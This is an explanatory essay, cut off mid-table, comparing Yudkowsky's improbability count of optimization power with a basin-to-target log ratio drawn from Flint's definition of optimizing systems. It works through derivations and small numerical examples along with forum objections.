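# Bits of optimization as the log ratio of basin measure to target measure

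## Two ways of counting optimization in bits

Theorists of agency use "optimization" broadly, for any process that brings a system into states of a particular, unusual kind. Examples include a thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees, a tree growing to its full height, and a chess program checkmating its opponent. This sense includes the narrower one used in computer science, the search for inputs that make a function as large or as small as possible. The usual unit for comparing how strongly processes optimize is the bit, and there are two ways to count bits. The improbability count is based on how unlikely the final state would have been without optimization, and the basin ratio is based on how wide a range of starting states leads to the same small set of end states.

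### States, sizes and surprise

Both counts require a configuration space, the set of all states the system can be in. For a coin lying on a table, the space has two states. For a ball in a valley, it contains every combination of position and velocity. A measure is a rule that gives each set of states a size. In a finite space, the simplest measure is the number of states in the set. In a continuous space, length, area or volume can serve as the measure. A measure that gives the whole space size 1 is a probability measure, and the size of a set is then the chance that a randomly drawn state falls inside it.

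The sets can differ in size by factors of billions, so both counts use logarithms to base 2. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number, so log₂ 8 is 3. The surprisal of an event is minus log₂ of its probability. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with a probability of one in four has 2 bits, and a certain event has 0.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, gives a small example. Someone ranks eight equally likely outcomes from best to worst, and a process achieves the second best. Two of the eight outcomes, or one quarter, are at least that good, so the process scores 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the fourth best 1 bit. The worst would have scored 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

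### Improbability of the outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, defined the count for the general case. It needs two inputs: the preference ordering of the agent or process, meaning a ranking of outcomes in which some may tie, and a measure on the space of outcomes. One adds up the measure of all outcomes that rank equal to or above the achieved one, divides by the measure of the whole space, and takes log₂ of the reciprocal. For an achieved outcome x:

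improbability count = −log₂ P(outcomes that rank at least as high as x)

Here P is the measure, scaled so that the whole space has size 1. It is the baseline distribution for judging how improbable an outcome is. A one-in-a-million result is about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion result is about 40. Yudkowsky chose the logarithm because real optimizers produce outcomes far less likely than these. For example, it would take many more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

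Ties lower the score. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Alex Altair, 2023) gives the example of flipping three coins and wanting as many heads as possible. All eight sequences are equally likely, but they fall into only four ranks. Three heads scores 3 bits. Two heads scores only 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences contain at least two heads. One head scores about 0.2 bits.

The formula depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on how much better one is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores about 0.6 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a defect and looks for a version that uses utilities, but doesn't find a satisfactory one. Altair thinks the ordering is enough. In his view, an agent needs numerical utilities to choose between gambles, but a system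 optimizes whenever its state moves up an ordering, even if it makes no choices.

Yudkowsky wanted the number to measure how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if they assumed no optimization process was present. P therefore has to describe the world as it would be without the optimizer. He added that the count "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence for an optimizer.

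A commenter on Yudkowsky's post qualified that last step. Evidence for an optimizer depends on how probable the outcome is with one compared to without one, but the improbability count uses only the probability without one. It also includes the probability of every better outcome, although none of those happened. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits then counts against there being an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right. The count still measures how high an outcome ranks, but one cannot read the bits directly as weight of evidence.

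The zero point is also a little odd. Because the count is never negative, chance alone scores above zero on average, about 1.1 bits for the eight equally likely outcomes above. Altair noticed the problem and compared the count to voltage, where only the difference between two points has a physical meaning. He expected to rely mostly on the difference in score between an earlier and a later state.

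Another exchange under the 2008 post shows that the count depends little on how a process reached its outcome. A commenter imagined two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and one with many. If the same fraction of each landscape lies at least as high as the peak found, finding either peak counts for the same number of bits, even though finding the highest of many seems harder. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison raised a question about effort, and that he was only integrating over a measure, not describing how the space looks to a particular search method.

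### Basins and targets

The other approach depends on the layout of the landscape. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defined an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from any starting point within a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite perturbations along the way.

His simplest example is a ball in a valley. The configuration space consists of the states of the ball and the valley together. The basin contains all the places in the valley where one could put the ball down, and the target set contains the low points where it comes to rest. A perturbation is a disturbance while the ball is rolling, such as a push that changes its position or speed. The ball still rolls to the bottom unless the push carries it over the rim. The system cannot recover from some other disturbances, such as the ball turning into a cube, which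 would stop it rolling.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, gravity alone can't get the ball there, but the robot can lift it over. He concludes that the system with the robot is more robust and that optimization comes in degrees. He also grants that the robot adds new weaknesses, since one flipped bit in its memory may stop it or reverse its goal.

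Billiard balls in motion do not meet the definition. They too come to rest, but if someone moves a ball while they are still rolling, they come to rest somewhere else, and Flint finds no target set that they return to. A satellite does not meet it either, because after a nudge it follows a new orbit.

A review that appears beneath Flint's essay points out that the clause about perturbations is redundant. If every state in the basin leads to the target, a push that leaves the system inside the basin cannot change where it ends up. This is correct as long as the configuration space includes everything the disturbance alters, including barriers and robots, and Flint does insist on describing the whole physical system. Robustness to disturbance therefore doesn't need to be measured separately from the size of the basin, because a system that recovers from larger pushes, or from pushes in more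 directions, has a larger basin.

The size of a basin can be less obvious than it looks. Flint's opening example is a short computer program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It holds a current estimate, computes the slope of the function (x² − 2)² at that point, takes a small step downhill and repeats. If one overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct the error. Flint takes the basin to be every number that the computer can represent, but arithmetic on his code gives a smaller one. From an estimate of −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two, which also minimizes the function. From any estimate further than about 22.4 from zero, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the numbers grow until the program fails. Between those limits, the starting points divide equally between the two roots by symmetry, so the basin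 of the positive root has a total length of about 22.4. The example still serves Flint's purpose, but it shows that one has to work out or measure a basin, even for a ten-line program.

The definition also depends on time. Any of these systems would decay into a uniform gas if sealed in a box for long enough, so none of them stays at its target forever. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or considering only where the system tends up to some stated time. A basin is therefore the set of states from which the system reaches the target within a stated time, or in the limit where the model allows one.

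### How Flint compares the two approaches

Flint names two differences from Yudkowsky's definition. Yudkowsky starts with an agent and a patch of the world it has already worked on, and infers the agent's power from the result. Flint does not assume that a system divides into something that optimizes and something that it optimizes. A robot and the vase it moves divide this way, but a growing tree does not, and Flint wants a definition that also applies to the tree.

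Flint and Yudkowsky also use different tests for whether something is optimization. Flint looks mainly at robustness, meaning whether the system would still reach its target after a disturbance. Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final configuration is. Given a ranking and a baseline, his count can be calculated from a single observed outcome, whereas Flint's test requires knowing what would have happened from other starting points.

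The review beneath the essay adds a third contrast. Improbability varies continuously as an outcome moves up the ranking, while a system either reaches a target set or does not. The reviewer preferred to treat success as a matter of degree, at least for agents. One can turn a ranking into a target set by choosing a threshold and counting every outcome above it as a success, but Flint's definition does not specify the threshold.

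### From "small relative to" to a number

Flint requires a target set that is "small relative to the basin of attraction" but gives no formula for how small. He proposes three other quantities, also without numerical scales. Robustness is the number of dimensions along which one can disturb the system, and how far. Duality is the degree to which the system splits into an engine and an object. Retargetability is how easily a microscopic change would give the system a different target.

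Readers on LessWrong, the forum where both essays appeared, noticed the gap. One commenter asked what "smaller" meant, and whether a system is still optimizing if its target has only one state fewer than the whole space. The commenter wondered whether to gauge optimizing power by a ratio of measures. That ratio compares the target with the total configuration space rather than with the basin, so it is closer to Yudkowsky's count than to Flint's definition. Flint's essay came up again in December 2022, in the comments on a page of short notes by the forum user DragonGod.

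Altair's work of March 2023 went furthest in formalizing the subject, but it used Yudkowsky's way of counting. Altair's "absolute optimization" of a state is the same as the improbability count. A companion piece, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), compares the path a system takes with the average over many starting states. This takes other starting points into account, as Flint does, but neither draft divides the size of a basin by the size of a target.

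The basin ratio takes Flint's phrase literally. It divides the measure of the basin by the measure of the target set and takes log₂ of the result. This gives a sensible answer to the commenter's puzzle. If a basin of 1,000 states leads to a target of 999, the ratio comes to about 0.001 bits, so the system barely optimizes. The square-root program scores much higher. It stops when the slope falls below one hundred-millionth, which happens in an interval about 1.25 billionths long around the root. A basin of length 22.4 is some 18 billion times as long, which makes about 34 bits. That figure assumes that only the estimate can vary. For the whole physical computer, which Flint would have us study, nobody can list the states in either set.

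| | Improbability count | Basin ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | −log₂ P(outcomes that rank at least as high as the achieved one) | log₂ (measure of the basin ÷ measure of the target set) |
| Applies to | one achieved outcome | a system and its dynamics |
| Inputs | a ranking of outcomes and a baseline distribution | a target set, the basin that leads to it and a measure on states |
| Origin | Yudkowsky's definition | Flint's definition, with "small relative to" read as a ratio |

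Both formulas compare a small set of good states with something larger and give an answer in bits. But getting 2 bits for the second best of eight outcomes required no information about where the process started, and getting 34 bits for the program required no claim about what would have happened if nobody had run it. Do the two formulas give the same number for the same system?

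## When the two counts give the same number

The two counts give the same number if the baseline for the improbability count is a random draw from the basin and the run ends in the target. If the baseline is a random draw from the whole configuration space, the improbability count is usually higher, by an amount that depends only on the size of the basin. Both results follow from the definitions, under conditions that are easy to overlook.

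Yudkowsky's post *Measuring Optimization Power* contains about the simplest case of agreement, an imaginary switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows whether the switch is at 1 or 0, and someone forces it to 1. This works from either position, so the basin contains both states and the target contains one. The basin ratio is log₂ (2 ÷ 1), or 1 bit. A random setting would have been right half the time, so the improbability count is also 1 bit. The two numbers must be equal here because the basin fills the whole space, although most basins are smaller than that.

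### The derivation

Let m be a probability measure on the configuration space, B the basin and T the target set. Then m(B) is the chance that a state drawn from m lies in the basin. Suppose that T lies inside B, so a system that starts in the target also ends there. Suppose also that a run has ended in T, and that T contains exactly the outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved. The improbability count is then −log₂ P(T), and only the baseline P remains to be chosen.

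Yudkowsky introduces his count as a way to quantify "how small a target is being hit, within how large a greater region". That phrase leaves the region open. Take it to be the basin. The baseline is then m restricted to B, which means drawing states according to m and throwing away every draw that falls outside the basin. The probability of hitting T is the share of the basin that the target occupies:

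P(T) = m(T) ÷ m(B)

improbability count = −log₂ [m(T) ÷ m(B)] = log₂ [m(B) ÷ m(T)] = basin ratio

Yudkowsky's own formula divides by the size of the whole space instead. With m on the whole space as the baseline, P(T) is simply m(T), and the count splits into two parts:

improbability count = log₂ [1 ÷ m(T)] = log₂ [m(B) ÷ m(T)] + log₂ [1 ÷ m(B)]

The first part is the basin ratio. The second is the surprisal, in bits, of finding a randomly drawn state inside the basin. This surprisal is never negative, so the whole-space count is never lower than the basin ratio, and the two are equal only if the states outside the basin have total measure zero. The split is the multiplication rule for probabilities, written in logarithms. The chance of landing in the target is the chance of landing in the basin times the chance of landing in the target given a landing in the basin.

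For example, a system might have 1,024 equally likely states and end up in a 4-state target from 256 of them, including the target states themselves. The basin ratio is log₂ (256 ÷ 4), or 6 bits. The whole-space count for a successful run is log₂ (1,024 ÷ 4), or 8 bits. The 2-bit difference comes from starting in the basin, which is a quarter of the space.

Flint writes in *The ground of optimization* that people care about optimizing systems because they can "tip the world into such a basin and then let go". On this view, the 2 bits for starting in the basin measure the tipping, and the 6 bits measure what the system does afterwards. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers only had to build the machine once, but the machine had to find good moves in every game.

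The whole-space count can be large mostly because the basin is a tiny part of the space. One of Flint's examples is a tree in a sealed region 100 metres on each side. The basin contains every arrangement of the atoms that includes a viable tree, even one that is still a seed, and the target contains the arrangements in which the tree is fully grown. Nearly all possible arrangements of the same atoms are a uniform gas, so only a tiny fraction include a viable tree at all. Flint shows that the target is small by comparing it with all the other ways of arranging the atoms, which establishes a large whole-space count. The basin ratio depends instead on the share of viable-tree arrangements in which the tree is fully grown, and he doesn't estimate that share. The branches and leaves of a grown tree can be arranged in far more ways than those of a seedling, so grown trees might well make up most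 of the basin, and the tree would then score close to 0 bits on the basin ratio.

### What the agreement requires

The 1,024-state system also shows what happens when each of the assumptions fails.

Suppose the basin still has 256 states, but two of the four target states lie outside it because a system that starts in either one leaves and never returns. The sizes haven't changed, so the basin ratio is still 6 bits. But a random draw from the basin now has only a 2 in 256 chance of hitting the target, so the count with the basin as baseline rises to 7 bits. The whole-space equation still holds, because it is just algebra, but its first part is no longer the surprisal of hitting the target from inside the basin.

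For the two counts to match, the run must also succeed. The basin ratio is a property of the system, so it stays at 6 bits even when a run starts in one of the other 768 states and fails. If the ranking distinguishes only success from failure, that run has the worst possible outcome, so its improbability count is 0.

With a finer ranking, the two counts can differ even in successful runs. If the four target states are ranked from best to worst, the count with the basin as baseline is 8 bits for the best, 7 for the second, about 6.4 for the third and 6 for the fourth. Only the fourth matches the basin ratio. For the counts to agree, the target has to be a threshold set of the ranking, meaning all outcomes at or above some level, and the achieved outcome has to be at that level. An outcome above that level adds bits that the basin ratio doesn't include.

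Finally, the size of the basin, the size of the target and the baseline must all come from the same measure. If someone counts states to get the 6 bits but judges improbability by a distribution that puts half of the basin's probability on the four target states, the improbability is only 1 bit.

In *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, the forum user DragonGod argued that probability is the right measure for all of these. The number of states fails as a measure when the space is infinite. A square-root program narrows the positive numbers to a small interval around the root, yet that interval contains as many real numbers as the whole positive line. DragonGod thinks the number of states can mislead in finite spaces too. If the basin has more states than the target but a lower probability, then moving from the basin to the target isn't optimization, since it was likely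 to happen anyway.

The second argument applies only when some of the target lies outside the basin. If the whole target is inside, no measure can make it larger than the basin, so the number of bits is never negative. Suppose instead that a basin has 100 states with a total probability of 1 in 100, and a target outside it has 10 states with a total probability of one half. Counting states gives 3.3 bits, and using probabilities gives minus 5.6. DragonGod's reason for using probabilities is sound in this case, but it doesn't settle which probabilities to use when the target is inside the basin.

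### The ratio as a change in probability

Time hardly appears in the derivation. It enters only through the definition of the basin, and bringing it out gives the ratio a second meaning. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, so that each starting state has exactly one future, and let the system run for a fixed time. B is then the set of states that the dynamics carry into T by the end of that time. If someone picks the starting state at random according to m, the system ends in the target whenever the start lies in B and never otherwise. The chance of being in the target at the end is therefore m(B). The chance of being there at the beginning is m(T). So:

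basin ratio = log₂ [chance of being in T at the end ÷ chance of being in T at the start]

The basin ratio is the logarithm of the factor by which the dynamics raise the probability of the target. In the 1,024-state system, that probability rises from 1 in 256 to 1 in 4, a factor of 64, which is again 6 bits. The surprisal of finding the system in its target falls from 8 bits at the start to 2 bits at the end.

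This reading helps with the objection that the improbability count is not a weight of evidence for an optimizer. Suppose an observer knows that the starting state was random, finds the system in its target, and wants to know whether the dynamics ran or the system stood still. This finding has a probability of 1 in 4 if the dynamics ran and 1 in 256 if nothing moved, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the dynamics by 64, or 6 bits. The whole-space count of 8 bits would overstate the evidence by the starting cost of 2 bits, because it ignores how often the dynamics miss the target. The basin ratio is a weight of evidence here, but only between these two hypotheses, and a system without its optimizer might well do something other than stand still.

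The ratio also grows as the system gets more time. Suppose the four target states stay where they are, 12 others reach the target in one step, 48 need two steps and 192 need three. The remaining 768 also stay where they are.

| Steps | States that end in the target | Basin ratio | Starting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 bits | 8 bits |
| 1 | 16 | 2 bits | 6 bits |
| 2 | 64 | 4 bits | 4 bits |
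| 3 or more | 256 | 6 bits | 2 bits |

The whole-space count for a success is 8 bits in every row. With no time to run, the system has done nothing, so a random state that is in the target is there by luck. With each further step, 2 more of the 8 bits are due to the dynamics rather than luck, until all 192 states have reached the target.

If the dynamics involve chance, the average probability of ending in the target from a random start replaces m(B). If each of the 256 states succeeded only half the time, this probability would be 1 in 8, and the log ratio would be 5 bits.

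The formula also works when the system can leave its target, a case that the derivation from the basin baseline had to exclude. The result is then negative if the dynamics make the target less likely than it was at the start. Dynamics that preserve m always give 0 bits, because the set they carry into T has the same measure as T.

### Altair's relative optimization

The second reading compares two moments of the same run. Altair's preferred quantity does so too, but it compares ranks rather than chances of success. For a state x, let pₓ be the baseline probability of all states that rank at least as high as x. His absolute optimization of x is log₂ (1 ÷ pₓ), which is the improbability count. His relative optimization is the difference in absolute optimization between an earlier state x and a later state y:

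relative optimization = log₂ (1 ÷ p_y) − log₂ (1 ÷ pₓ) = log₂ (pₓ ÷ p_y)

A system that stays in the same state scores 0, and so does one that moves between tied states. Moving up the ranking scores positive bits, and the scores of successive moves add up, so moving back down by the same route cancels them. A system that starts at the lowest rank has a pₓ of 1, so its relative optimization equals the absolute optimization of the state it reaches. In Altair's example of three coins, going from two heads (1 bit) to three (3 bits) scores 2 bits, and going from no heads to three scores 3.

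Altair lets the baseline change between the two moments, since an observer may expect different things of the system later. If it does change, the rules in the previous paragraph no longer hold in general, and a system could be counted as producing bits of optimization without moving. Altair's count agrees with the basin ratio only if it uses the same baseline for both moments.

For the two counts to agree, the states that rank at least as high as the starting state must also be exactly the states in the basin, because relative optimization uses pₓ where the basin ratio uses m(B). In the 1,024-state system, a ranking with three levels meets this condition. The 4 target states are at the top, the other 252 states of the basin are in the middle, and the remaining 768 are at the bottom. A run from the middle to the top scores log₂ (256 ÷ 4), or 6 bits. If the ranking has only two levels, target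 and everything else, every start outside the target is at the bottom, so pₓ is 1 and the same run scores 8 bits.

For Altair, how optimized a state is depends on the state alone and not on what will become of it. So a ranking can't put the basin above the states outside it just because states in the basin lead to the target. In one of his examples, a rocket carries samples from a distant planet back to Earth, and states are ranked by whether the sample is safely home. A sample sitting in a working rocket before launch ranks no higher than a sample that blew up on the way.

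The ranking may still happen to pick out the basin. If a ball rolls in a single valley surrounded by a high plain, and lower positions rank higher, then the basin is exactly the set of positions below the rim. The match fails if there is a second valley with 256 positions, all lower than the rim of the first valley but none as low as its bottom. A ball that rolls from the rim of the first valley to the bottom now scores 7 bits instead of 6, because 512 positions rank at least as high as its start instead of 256. Its basin has not changed, and the ball could never have rolled into the other valley.

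Whether the two counts agree also depends on the starting point. Suppose every position in the single valley has a different height, except the four at the bottom. Under relative optimization, only a ball released at the highest point then scores the full 6 bits. One released from the 128th lowest position scores 5, and the average over all 256 positions is about 4.6. Relative optimization measures the distance a particular run covered, while the basin ratio is the same for every run in the basin.

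### DragonGod's "work"

DragonGod reached nearly the same formula from physics. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* describes optimization as movement from one macrostate to another. In physics, a macrostate is a set of detailed states that share a large-scale property, such as all the arrangements of gas molecules with the same temperature. DragonGod defines a configuration's macrostate as the set of all configurations at least as good as it. These are the configurations the process would be willing to switch to, if we treat it as having intentions. The "work" of the process is the difference in entropy between its starting and ending macrostates.

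For equally likely states, the entropy of a set in bits is log₂ of the number of states. If the starting macrostate is the basin of 256 states, its entropy is 8 bits. The target of 4 states has an entropy of 2 bits, so the work is 6 bits. The surprisals are 2 bits for the basin and 8 bits for the target, which also differ by 6 bits.

When states are not equally likely, entropy in its usual sense and surprisal can come apart. A set with a small total probability may spread it evenly over many states and so have a high entropy. DragonGod requires better destinations to have smaller probabilities and to need more work, and only the difference of surprisals guarantees this:

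work = log₂ [P(starting macrostate) ÷ P(final macrostate)]

With a single objective, this is Altair's relative optimization. It too becomes the basin ratio when the starting macrostate is the basin and the final macrostate is the target.

DragonGod's definition lists the basin and the target separately from the objective, even though it might seem possible to infer either from the other. In *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, DragonGod considered dropping one but kept both, arguing that the measure of work would otherwise stop making intuitive sense. The two valleys support this, because we can't work out where the ball can go from the heights alone, or how to rank the places it passes through from its destination alone.

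The definition also allows several objectives. One configuration is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on every objective. A move that improves one objective without harming any other leads to a macrostate inside the old one, so its work is never negative. If a move gains on one objective and loses on another, neither macrostate contains the other. The formula still gives a number, but the derivation from the basin baseline does not apply, because it compares a region with a part of itself.

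The name "work" is a correction to Yudkowsky's "optimization power". In physics, power is work per unit of time. Neither count's formula includes time or any other resource, so DragonGod would keep "power" for a rate such as bits per second, and would measure efficiency in bits per joule or per computing step. A commenter beneath *Measuring Optimization Power* had made a similar complaint, that the quantity ignored the number of trials, and asked why it was not called a "factor". That name would suit the basin-ratio count, which is the logarithm of a factor.

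### Averages over random starts

We can also average the score over many random starts, including those that fail. With the whole space as the baseline, a quarter of the starts in the 1,024-state system score 8 bits and the rest score 0, so the expected score is 2 bits. The number of bits needed to start in the basin, log₂ [1 ÷ m(B)], is also 2 here, but only by coincidence. In general, the expected score is m(B) × log₂ [1 ÷ m(T)], the probability of success times the score for a success.

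Another kind of average compares the whole distribution of states before and after the run, usually with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. If each event has probability q before the run and p after, the divergence is the sum of p × log₂ (p ÷ q) over all possible events. *Relative Entropy and Proximity of Quantum Field Theories* (2014) explains that the divergence is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions agree, and measures the information lost in using q as a model of p.

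Divide the 1,024 states into target and non-target. The probability of the target goes from 1/256 to 1/4, and the probability of missing it goes from 255/256 to 3/4:

divergence = ¼ × log₂ 64 + ¾ × log₂ [(3/4) ÷ (255/256)] ≈ 1.50 − 0.31 = 1.19 bits

The first term is the basin ratio times the chance of success. The second is negative because the dynamics make a miss less likely. The divergence is therefore lower than the basin ratio whenever the dynamics raise the probability of the target but sometimes miss it.

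A hit provides 6 bits of evidence that the dynamics ran, and a miss provides about 0.4 bits against. The divergence, 1.19 bits, is the average of the two over many runs. The same physics paper shows that, for large samples, the chance that N independent draws from one distribution would look like draws from another shrinks exponentially with N times the divergence. If the system stood still, the chance of finding a quarter of 100 random states in the target would be roughly 1 in 2¹¹⁹.

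The divergence isn't symmetric, as *Relative Entropy and Proximity of Quantum Field Theories* also notes, and swapping "before" and "after" in the example gives only 0.38 bits. It also depends on how finely one divides the space. If one tracks all 1,024 states separately, with each target state collecting 64 starting states and the other 768 staying put, the divergence is 1.5 bits. Because all states were equally likely at the start, this is also the drop in the whole system's entropy, from 10 bits to 8.5.

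These averages and the basin ratio can rank two systems in opposite orders. One example pairs the system above with a system that reaches a 64-state target from all 1,024 starting states, with 16 leading to each target state.

| | Basin 256, target 4 | Basin 1,024, target 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Basin ratio | 6 bits | 4 bits |
| Whole-space count for a success | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| Starting cost | 2 bits | 0 bits |
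| Expected count over random starts | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Divergence, target against the rest | 1.19 bits | 4 bits |
| Divergence over all states | 1.5 bits | 4 bits |

The system with the small basin has the higher basin ratio because its target is a smaller fraction of its basin. The other system scores higher on every average because its basin fills the space, so it never fails from a random start. Its starting cost is therefore zero, and all its other scores are 4 bits. Yudkowsky's switch gave 1 bit on both counts for the same reason.

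## What fixes the target set

Both counts need a target set, which can be defined in two ways. Yudkowsky starts from an externally supplied ordering of outcomes and takes the target to be every outcome ranked at least as high as the one achieved. Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, equates the target with an attractor, the set of states that the system's own dynamics lead to. The two definitions can give very different sets for the same system.

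### Orderings and attractors

An attractor exists whether or not anyone wants the system to end up there. A commenter on Flint's essay asked whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy turns the galaxy into a system that optimizes for an even bigger black hole. If the dynamics alone fix the target set, the answer seems to be yes.

If an ordering defines the target set, the set depends on who does the ranking. Setting Yudkowsky's world-saving switch gives off a little waste heat, perhaps a single photon. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether another mind might see only the photon and conclude that a photon maximizer had accidentally hit a switch. The definition allows this, so the number of bits always depends on the ordering as well as the system.

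Flint's satellite example shows how much depends on the choice of target. He says a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a nudge permanently changes its orbit. Later in the essay he lists it as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in which the system repeats a loop of states. The first claim is right for an idealized orbit, since a satellite in a limit cycle would return to its original orbit after a nudge. But a reader pointed out that air drag slows real satellites, so they tend towards a different target, scorched wreckage on the ground. If the satellite has a rocket that corrects its course, the chosen orbit becomes the attractor instead, at least while the fuel lasts.

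The dynamics also leave open whether the target set should be a single attractor or several together. In the 1,024-state system, each of the four target states is reached from 64 starting states, including itself, and the system stays there once it arrives. Each target state is therefore an attractor, with a log ratio of log₂ (64 ÷ 1), or 6 bits, the same as for all four together. The values match only because the four basins are equal in size. If the basins had 192, 32, 24 and 8 starting states, their separate log ratios would be about 7.6, 5, 4.6 and 3 bits, while the log ratio for the group would still be 6 bits.

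Flint groups resting states together, counting all the low points of a valley, or all the shapes of a fully grown tree, as one target. This is sensible, but the dynamics determine only where a system comes to rest, so someone still has to decide which resting states count as the same success.

### A ratio for every threshold

An ordering with many levels gives one target for each possible cutoff. The strictest target contains only the best outcome, and each looser one contains all the stricter ones. Each target has its own basin and therefore its own ratio.

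Suppose someone ranks the four resting states from best to worst, with all other states below them. In one version of the system, 192 starting states lead to the best resting state, and 32, 24 and 8 lead to the second, third and fourth best. In the other version these numbers are reversed, so only 8 starting states lead to the best resting state and 192 lead to the fourth best.

| What counts as success | Whole-space count for an outcome at the threshold | Basin ratio, most runs end in the best state | Basin ratio, most runs end in the fourth best |
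|---|---|---|---|
| Best state only | 10 bits | 7.6 bits | 3 bits |
| Best two | 9 bits | 6.8 bits | 4 bits |
| Best three | 8.4 bits | 6.4 bits | 4.4 bits |
| All four | 8 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits |

The two systems score the same if all four states count as success, and differ by 4.6 bits if only the best one does. The improbability count is the same for both at every threshold, because it doesn't use the basin.

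The last column also shows why setting the threshold at the achieved outcome works badly for the basin ratio. A run of the second system that ends in the best state would get 3 bits, and one that ends in the fourth best would get 6. The better outcome gets the lower number because the ratio measures how much the dynamics raise the chance of doing at least that well. These dynamics make the best state only 8 times as likely as at the start, but make the best four states together 64 times as likely. For the basin ratio, one should therefore fix the threshold before the run, or give the ratio at every threshold.

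### Goals without a finishing line

Flint's definition separates target states from all others without ranking them, and several readers objected to that. In her review of *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy thought it more natural for agents to use utility functions, which grade every state, than to divide states into good and bad. Another commenter argued that Flint needs a grading anyway, because the definition requires a system to "evolve towards" its target. Either the system must actually arrive, or one needs some way to tell which states are closer. The commenter saw little point in also separating the target from the rest if all the states are already ranked.

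Sometimes there is no obvious cutoff between target states and the rest. One commenter gave the example of a traveller who wants to go as fast as possible. No set of states can serve as the target, because at any speed the traveller will still try to go faster. Flint had found the same problem with a person working to make money. He took the target to be a high bank balance, but noted that a balance has no upper bound, so there is "no fixed point but rather a continuous gradient".

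A family of thresholds handles both cases, provided each comes with a time. Suppose a vehicle gains 10 metres per second each minute. Half of all starting states have a speed of at least 10 metres per second, a quarter have at least 20, and so on, halving with every further 10. After five minutes, the vehicle is doing at least 100 if it started at 50 or more. That covers 1 in 32 starting states, while only 1 in 1,024 were already at 100 or more. The ratio is 32, which is 5 bits. A threshold of 200 also gives 5 bits. A threshold of 30 gives only 3, because every start now passes it and one in eight had passed it already. The log ratio is defined for each threshold and time, even though the vehicle never settles at any speed and so has no attractor.

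Thresholds restore the order of outcomes that a yes-or-no target discards, but how much better one outcome is than another has to be specified separately. A utility function contains both. Suppose the four ranked states are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of utility, and all other states are worth nothing. Passing each threshold then adds one unit, so the expected utility is the sum of the chances of passing each one. From a random start, this is about 0.90 for the system that favours the best state and about 0.35 for the one that favours the fourth best. These values are in units of utility, not bits, and already include the risk of starting outside the basin.

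### Variables that nobody cares about

Another objection in the comments on Flint's essay concerns the choice of configuration space. A commenter pointed out that one can always add dummy variables to a system's description and stipulate that the dynamics reset them to zero after each time step. Each added variable enlarges the basin but not the attractor, so any system with an attractor can look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer.

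Adding k two-valued variables to the 1,024-state system splits each old state into 2ᵏ versions. With k = 10, the basin grows from 256 states to 256 × 1,024 = 262,144. The attractor still has four states, because only the versions with all ten added variables at zero persist.

basin ratio = log₂ (262,144 ÷ 4) = 16 bits

The system did nothing new for the original variables, yet its count rose from 6 bits to 16. With the attractor as the target, the whole-space count also rose by 10 bits, from 8 to 18.

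An ordering can prevent this. If it ranks states only by the original variables, all 1,024 versions of a target state tie. The target then has 4 × 1,024 states, or 4,096:

basin ratio = log₂ (262,144 ÷ 4,096) = 6 bits

This works for any k, as long as the dummies don't influence the other variables and are independent of them under the measure. The basin and the target then grow by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. *Measuring Optimization Power* relies on the same kind of indifference when it ignores the photon from the switch, because people care about the switch and not the waste heat.

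The commenter's less extreme example was a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. If the variable has 64 bits, the log ratio is 64 bits, well above the 34 for the square-root program. An ordering doesn't remove this result if someone wants a zero there, because only one of the variable's 2⁶⁴ values is a success and the program reaches it from all of them. The log ratio measures how far the states narrow down, not how hard the program is to write, which is why the number seems too high for such a simple program.

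The commenter considered using Occam's razor to choose the configuration space, which would remove needless variables, but expected the result to still depend on the observer's prior assumptions. Ideally, any two observers would agree to within a constant. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, has this property because switching programming languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits. Basin ratios with attractors as targets lack this property, because two observers who disagree about k dummy variables get results that differ by k bits, and k has no limit.

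### Targets named after the fact

An ordering does little to fix the target set if an observer can invent it after seeing the outcome. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string, an observer could claim that a mind wanted exactly that string, and the improbability count would be 30 bits. Attractors raise a similar concern. One reader of Flint's essay thought that calling something an optimizer depends mostly on whether its end states feel to the observer like a natural class, which depends on what the observer has seen before.

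Yudkowsky raises the coin problem in *Measuring Optimization Power* and answers it with the minimum message length principle. Under this version of Occam's razor, the best hypothesis gives the shortest total message, counting both the hypothesis and the data described with its help. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is makes the message longer, so the claim is justified only if it shortens the description of events by more than that. For the coin string, naming the target takes 30 bits and saves 30, so nothing is gained. If the same string came up again, the claim would save another 30 bits, since the target would not need to be named again.

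The 1,024-state system has about 45.5 billion possible four-state targets, so specifying an arbitrary one takes log₂ of that number, or about 35.4 bits. Reporting where a run ended normally takes 10 bits. Once the listener knows the target and that every run hits it, 2 bits are enough to identify the final state, so each run saves 8 bits.

| Runs, all ending in the target | Message without a target | Message with a target | Net saving |
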